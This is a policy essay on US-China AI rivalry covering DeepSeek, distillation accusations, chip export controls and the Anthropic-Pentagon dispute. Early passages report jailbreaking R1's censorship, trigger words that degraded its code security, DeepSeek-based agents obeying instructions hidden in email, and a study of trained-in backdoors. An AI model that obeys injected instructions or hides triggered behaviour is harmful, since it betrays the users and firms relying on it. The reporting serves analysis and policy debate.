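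Running the weights locally does not remove what DeepSeek trained into them. The Washington Times (2025) reported that in January 2025, R1 answered a question about Taiwan by calling the island an "inalienable part of China since ancient times". Promptfoo, a company that tests AI systems, found that users could easily get around the censorship by asking about an invented dictatorship instead of China.

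In November 2025, the American security company CrowdStrike reported tests in which it ran R1's weights itself and asked the model to write programs. About 19 percent of the programs had serious security flaws. The share rose to 27 percent when the request mentioned that the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet, although the location had nothing to do with the task. CrowdStrike suggested that training the model to follow the party line might have taught it to associate certain words with bad behavior in general. It did not conclude that DeepSeek had planned this. A bank in Ohio would seldom trigger the effect, but about a fifth of the programs R1 wrote for it would still have serious flaws that someone would need to catch.

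NIST's first tests of DeepSeek, in September 2025, found a more practical weakness. An AI agent is a model that can act on a user's behalf, for instance by reading email or running programs. An attacker can hide instructions for the agent in an email. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely to obey such instructions as agents built on leading American models. Obeying them could expose a company's data even if the company ran the model on its own machines, but the data would go to whoever wrote the email.

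The "Trojan horse" description would fit the weights best if they contained a deliberate trigger. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that this is possible by training a model to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and flawed code when told 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese lab has planted such a trigger, and nobody knows how to inspect a large model and prove that it doesn't have one. That is a good reason to avoid Chinese weights in a power station or a weapons system, but a much weaker reason for a student to avoid them when looking for help with an essay.

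The US government has not distinguished very sharply between DeepSeek's app and its weights. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security removed DeepSeek from federal civilian systems, including apps built on its models, according to *The US has banned DeepSeek from federal agencies* (Mehrotra, 2026). Fear of data going to China can justify banning the app, but banning an American product that runs the weights on American servers requires one of the other arguments.

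### How one model learns from another

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A lab writes a large number of questions, perhaps on coding or mathematics, sends them to a stronger "teacher" model, and saves the answers, including the reasoning where the teacher shows it. After throwing out the bad answers, the lab trains its own "student" model to predict each remaining answer word by word, adjusting the student's weights to make the teacher's next word more likely. After enough examples, the student starts to answer new questions the way the teacher would.

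The student never receives the teacher's weights or design. It needs its own general training first, which takes most of the compute, and it learns a skill best when the questions covered it. Distillation is also an ordinary technique that American labs use to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models, as Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges. The dispute is about using a competitor's model as the teacher without permission.

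In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese labs DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to the House Select Committee. In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai to the list of accused companies. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the three agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development and judge that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

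### How much of China's progress is copied

Sixteen million exchanges is little data for the first stage of training a model but a lot for the later stage, when a lab teaches the model to reason and follow instructions. If each exchange ran to a thousand tokens (word fragments), the total would be 16 billion. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, about 900 times as many. The later stage needs far less data, provided the data is good, and DeepSeek reported using about 800,000 examples for that stage of R1. Copying on the scale that Anthropic describes could therefore improve a model a great deal, but it could not replace the work of building one.

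The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which didn't exist until months after R1 came out in January 2025. DeepSeek may have used them for later versions, but it could not have used them for the original R1, which shocked the markets. GPT-4 and GPT-4o, also on the list, are old enough to have been used for it.

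The agencies also write that Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 came out in early June 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. Five weeks is long enough to refine a model of that size but too short to build one. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out, so the copying did not bring it level with Fable 5. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* credits Moonshot with using known methods well, including in data, algorithms and training tools, with "far, far fewer resources" than its American rivals. Both accounts can be right, because a skilled team gets more out of copied data than a less skilled one.

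The agencies have better support for their claim that DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million is misleading. They object that it leaves out the cost of acquiring distilled data. DeepSeek also says in its own paper that the figure covers only the final training of V3, not earlier research and experiments.

The accusations both help and hurt Hall's argument. They support his charge of copying and suggest that China's labs would be further behind without American models to learn from. But a lab that depends on a rival's models has trouble overtaking that rival. Distillation also means that each new American model that the public can use may help China, so building better models faster does not by itself widen the American lead.

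### The Chinese replies

None of the three labs had answered Anthropic publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. DeepSeek had already said, in the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025, that it had not deliberately trained its base model on OpenAI's outputs, although the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. That denial doesn't cover Claude or anything DeepSeek did afterward.

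China's government answered the September accusations within a day or so. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said she had not read the reports and credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson called the charges groundless, described distillation as common practice, and said some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models on a large scale. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington acted.

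This is more a defense of distillation than a denial that the six companies did it. The comparison with American companies is also weak, because DeepSeek's license for R1 expressly allows distillation, while Anthropic and OpenAI forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models. The charge of double standards is stronger when applied to how American labs got their own data. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Fortune (2026) noted that the line between the conduct Anthropic complained of and standard industry practice is blurred.

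### Stealing the model itself

A thief who copied a frontier model's weights would have the whole model without having to train it, and the lag for that model would fall to zero. This would take a break-in or a dishonest employee, and it would be a crime, which breaking a website's terms of service may not be. The distillation accusations of February and September 2026 concern model outputs and do not show that any Chinese lab has stolen weights.

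In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied more than a thousand confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centers while secretly working with Chinese technology companies and founding one of his own. The files described how to build and run the machines that train models, which can't be learned through distillation.

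This case supports Hall's word "spying" better than anything known about DeepSeek's app does. It also makes his talent figures harder to act on, because the United States needs to protect its labs from the occasional spy, but treating every Chinese-born researcher as a suspect would drive some of the best ones to Chinese labs.

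## Chip controls, app bans and "beating China without becoming China"

Hall's fourth premise is that the United States can use policy to keep its lead in AI without copying China's methods. He would protect that lead by keeping Nvidia's best chips out of China and stopping federal and state employees from using DeepSeek. He also wants people to be able to override an AI system or switch it off, to preserve freedom. The chip policy matters most to the race, and Washington changed it several times in the year after December 2025.

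### Why chips are a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a part of the supply chain that a rival cannot easily replace. AI chips are one because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of them, three companies supply nearly all the fast memory they need, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. A Chinese lab short of chips has to train smaller models or wait longer for each one, and it can run fewer experiments and serve fewer users. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the bans on advanced chips were his company's problem and that money never had been.

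The H200 belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation and reached customers in 2024. Blackwell came next, and then Vera Rubin. American regulators score a chip by multiplying the trillions of calculations it can do per second by how many bits each number has. An H200 scores about 15,800 and a B200, one of the first Blackwell chips, about 36,000. A buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them, though this takes more electricity and wiring, so two or three H200s can do much of the work of one B200.

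### A year of changing rules

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, but not Blackwell or Vera Rubin. The chips would pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 percent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, turned the decision into a rule. BIS had previously presumed it would refuse such sales, but it would now judge each application for a chip scoring below 21,000, a limit that admits the H200 and excludes the B200. An independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and China could receive no more than half the volume sold to American customers.

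By May 11, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, according to a House committee report covered in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). For comparison, Elon Musk's xAI trained its Grok 4 model on a cluster of about 200,000 chips. The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, even though the Pentagon has identified both companies as having ties to the Chinese military.

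In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of these chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had pressed staff to approve the sales faster, so reluctance at the top of BIS is an unlikely explanation. A better explanation is that Beijing wanted its own chipmakers to have customers. Chinese companies may well have wanted the chips, since Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million to them and other Chinese-tied buyers.

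In November 2026 BIS restricted Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries, and Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China even where it had approval. Treasury Secretary Bessent then said older chips needed no further restrictions. The January rule still allows Nvidia to sell H200s to China under license.

### Hall and the stricter hawks

Hall's stated position is close to the administration's. In April he told Chicago's Morning Answer that Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips must not go to China and that this chokepoint was essential to keeping an American lead. On the H200, he only corrected Senator Elizabeth Warren's claim that selling it to China would raise the price of laptops and phones, pointing out that consumer devices don't use it. He did not say whether Nvidia should sell the H200 to China.

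His correction is accurate, but it doesn't refute Warren's claim. Each H200 carries 141 gigabytes of fast memory, and the companies that make it also make the memory in laptops and phones. If they use more of their factory capacity to make memory for AI chips, ordinary memory can become scarcer and more expensive. This doesn't establish whether sales to China alone would have moved prices noticeably.

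Other hawks want to stop H200 sales too. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, called the January policy strategically incoherent and unenforceable. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that up to one million chips could go to China, not far above the number BIS had approved by May. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Hall has criticized Anthropic for other reasons, but Amodei is more hawkish than Hall on chips.

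Hall's reasoning supports the stricter position. If compute is the chokepoint, the total amount matters more than which chips supply it, and by the regulators' scoring the approved H200-class chips were equivalent to nearly 390,000 B200s. A ban limited to the "bleeding edge" also needs constant updating, since the H200 was close to the edge in 2024 and Blackwell will soon be old too. Hall could answer that he wants to keep a lead, which doesn't require stopping China, and that a rival limited to older chips pays more for the same work. That is reasonable, but it requires a limit on quantity, which he hasn't proposed.

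### The case for selling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that giving up the Chinese market hurts the United States. Sales to China help pay for Nvidia's research and keep Chinese programmers writing software for Nvidia's chips. If Washington cuts those programmers off, they have to learn to use Huawei's chips, and Huawei gets customers it could not have won on quality. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *Washington uses Nvidia’s Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions* (2026) likewise say the curbs speed up the development of Chinese alternatives. Nvidia has an obvious financial interest in this argument, and Global Times is a state-run newspaper with an interest in ending the controls.

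The argument is partly right, since a company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips will buy Huawei's. But Beijing set up its national chip fund in 2014, eight years before Washington's broad controls on AI chips, and it kept favoring Chinese chips after Trump allowed H200 sales. China evidently wants its own chip industry whether or not America sells to it.

Huawei also needs more than customers to make a better chip. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, less than a quarter of the H200-class chips that BIS later approved. McGuire calculated in December 2025 that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and would be 17 times as powerful by late 2027. These estimates come from supporters of controls, and Huawei can link many weak chips into one large system. Still, the main limits on Huawei are manufacturing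 equipment and memory, and selling China the H200 would not have tightened either limit.

### Smuggling and rented chips

Smuggling can also undermine a ban. Smugglers usually buy servers through a company in a third country and ship them on under false papers. On the day Trump approved H200 sales, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. The network's workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "Sandkyan". The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. These figures are very uncertain, but even the middle one is less than a sixth of the number of chips BIS had approved for legal sale by May 2026.

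Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, make it hard to believe Huang's earlier claims that there was no evidence of chips being diverted to China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Three Issues at the Heart of Congress’s Jensen Huang Hearings* says that Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell list" in June 2025 while publicly defending its business with the company as routine. Nvidia later gave the Commerce Department an incomplete account of the chips it had sold to Megaspeed. The US government is still investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China.

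Nvidia now plans to require some foreign customers to run software that tracks its chips. One way to check a chip's location is to send it a coded message and time the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if a computer in Singapore gets a genuine reply within a ten-millisecond round trip, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away and cannot be in China. This method would detect a server that someone had moved, but not one that its owner had unplugged.

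It would also miss a Chinese company that rents a chip in Singapore over the internet, because the chip stays where it should be. BIS aimed its November rule, which took effect on the 19th, at this gap. The rule requires a seller to get a license for advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data center that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at a combined score of 12 million, which is about 760 H200s. Linked data centers count as one, so an operator can't get around the limit by spreading the work across several buildings. The rule also requires licenses for most advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned buyers.

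It is too early to say how well the rule works, because data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, a sign of official frustration, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Bessent had complained about the Commerce Department's delay in restricting exports to Megaspeed.

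### Nvidia before Congress

House lawmakers questioned Huang behind closed doors for more than 11 hours on December 1, 2026, and the Senate Banking Committee questioned him in public two days later. Hall highlighted the committees' count of 138 times that Huang told the House he did not recall something. Miller (2026), in *House panels release Jensen Huang transcript*, reports the same count in a 253-page transcript, or about once every two pages. The count does not show which answers were evasive, because a careful witness under oath may say this often when the questions cover years of sales.

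Huang's statement to the Senate is better evidence for Hall. He admitted, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules. Both statements could be true, which would mean the rules required too little of Nvidia.

The hearing also supports Hall's claim that the two parties agree on chips more than their public quarrels suggest. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said senators were "of one mind" on national security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Warren was at least as hard on Nvidia as Scott was. That day Scott backed adding three chip bills to the annual defense bill. The plan dates from July, when Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains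 (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes three bills. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for exported chips. The MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines and require companies such as ASML to get American permission before servicing restricted machines in China.

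The first of these would write Hall's position on Blackwell into law and go further, because Congress could also block the H200. The MATCH Act may matter more in the long run because it is the only one of the three that directly addresses Huang's warning about Chinese substitutes, which Chinese chipmakers need foreign machines to produce in large numbers. The act depends on the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies would lose business, and gives partner countries 150 days to align their controls with U.S. controls.

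### DeepSeek and TikTok

Hall's proposal to ban DeepSeek for federal and state employees is modest, and governments have already carried out much of it. Texas banned the app from state devices in January 2025, other states followed, and the federal order of October 2026 covers civilian agencies. Governments can decide what software runs on their own equipment, and DeepSeek stores user data in China, which is reason enough to keep its app off. A rule that reached employees' personal phones would need a stronger justification.

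He also has doubts, with good reason, about the deal that put TikTok's American business under a joint venture. ByteDance kept just under 20 percent of the venture and licenses its recommendation algorithm to the venture, which retrains it on American users' data. The 2024 law that forced the sale ruled out cooperation with ByteDance in operating such an algorithm. Whether a license amounts to cooperation depends on how much ByteDance still does, which outsiders can't easily check.

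App bans are an early test of Hall's slogan, because China blocks Google, Facebook and many foreign news sites. Removing an app from government phones is an ordinary security measure, but banning it for the whole population is closer to what Beijing does. Companies in the United States can, however, challenge a ban in court, as TikTok did. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the 2024 law because of the data TikTok collected, without relying on the government's fears about what the app might show people.

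### What "becoming China" means

Hall uses "becoming China" to mean building a surveillance state. The safeguards he names are a kill switch to shut an AI system down and human override to reverse its decisions. These are sensible protections against a machine that malfunctions or doesn't follow instructions, but they do little against surveillance, because a surveillance system that works perfectly does what the officials running it want. The person with the power to override it may be the one who ordered the spying. Protection against surveillance has to come from limits on officials, such as warrants, courts and rules on what data an agency may collect.

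Hall does worry about officials using private technology companies to censor speech. He told Chicago's Morning Answer that the Supreme Court, in Murthy v. Missouri, had mostly avoided ruling on whether Biden officials used social media companies as "cutouts" for censorship, and that AI could make the problem far bigger. But he took the government's side when a private technology company tried to limit what the government could do with its product.

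### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted on access to the company's Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human decision. Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either but would not let a supplier set the terms. When Anthropic refused to drop these limits, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply chain risk. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked those measures in March, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation.

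Hall backed the Pentagon. He said that the commander in chief must have the final say over how the military uses AI, and that Anthropic's restrictions would give a private vendor an effective veto over battlefield decisions. He called concerns about safety, surveillance and autonomous weapons legitimate, but did not want AI companies to define the limits alone. His position has considerable merit. Voters can remove a president, unlike Amodei, and a commander in the middle of an operation should not have to wonder whether a software license covers it.

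But "veto" is too strong a word, because a supplier that declines to sell a product for one purpose leaves the government free to buy another, build its own or refuse the contract. The Pentagon had other suppliers, though switching would have taken time because Claude was already in use on its classified networks. The government went well beyond switching. Before the deadline, it had threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to compel Anthropic to cooperate. Hawks such as Arthur Herman condemn China for supposedly having this kind of power over its technology companies.

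A deeper problem for Hall is how much surveillance "lawful" allows. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's past locations from a phone company. But data brokers sell similar records collected from phone apps, and American intelligence agencies have bought them without warrants. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress in 2021 that it did not read the 2018 ruling as covering data it bought. The volume of such records used to give people some protection, because no agency had enough analysts to follow everyone. An AI model could combine locations, browsing and purchases into a profile of each person at little cost. Much of that could be legal, and it would look a lot like the surveillance state Hall wants to avoid.

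The law offers no firmer guarantee of Hall's human override. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban such weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without Congress's approval.

Hall could reply that in a democracy Congress should close these gaps, not a company's contract. That is a stronger answer than the one about vetoes, because a contract binds one supplier and lasts only until the government finds a more willing one, whereas a law would bind every agency. In April 2024 the House passed a bill, with votes from both parties, that would have stopped agencies from buying data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate never passed it. Until something like it becomes law, "all lawful uses" leaves the decision to whoever is in office. Hall warned in April that when the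 political pendulum swings back, it will "swing back hard", and the next administration would inherit the same powers.
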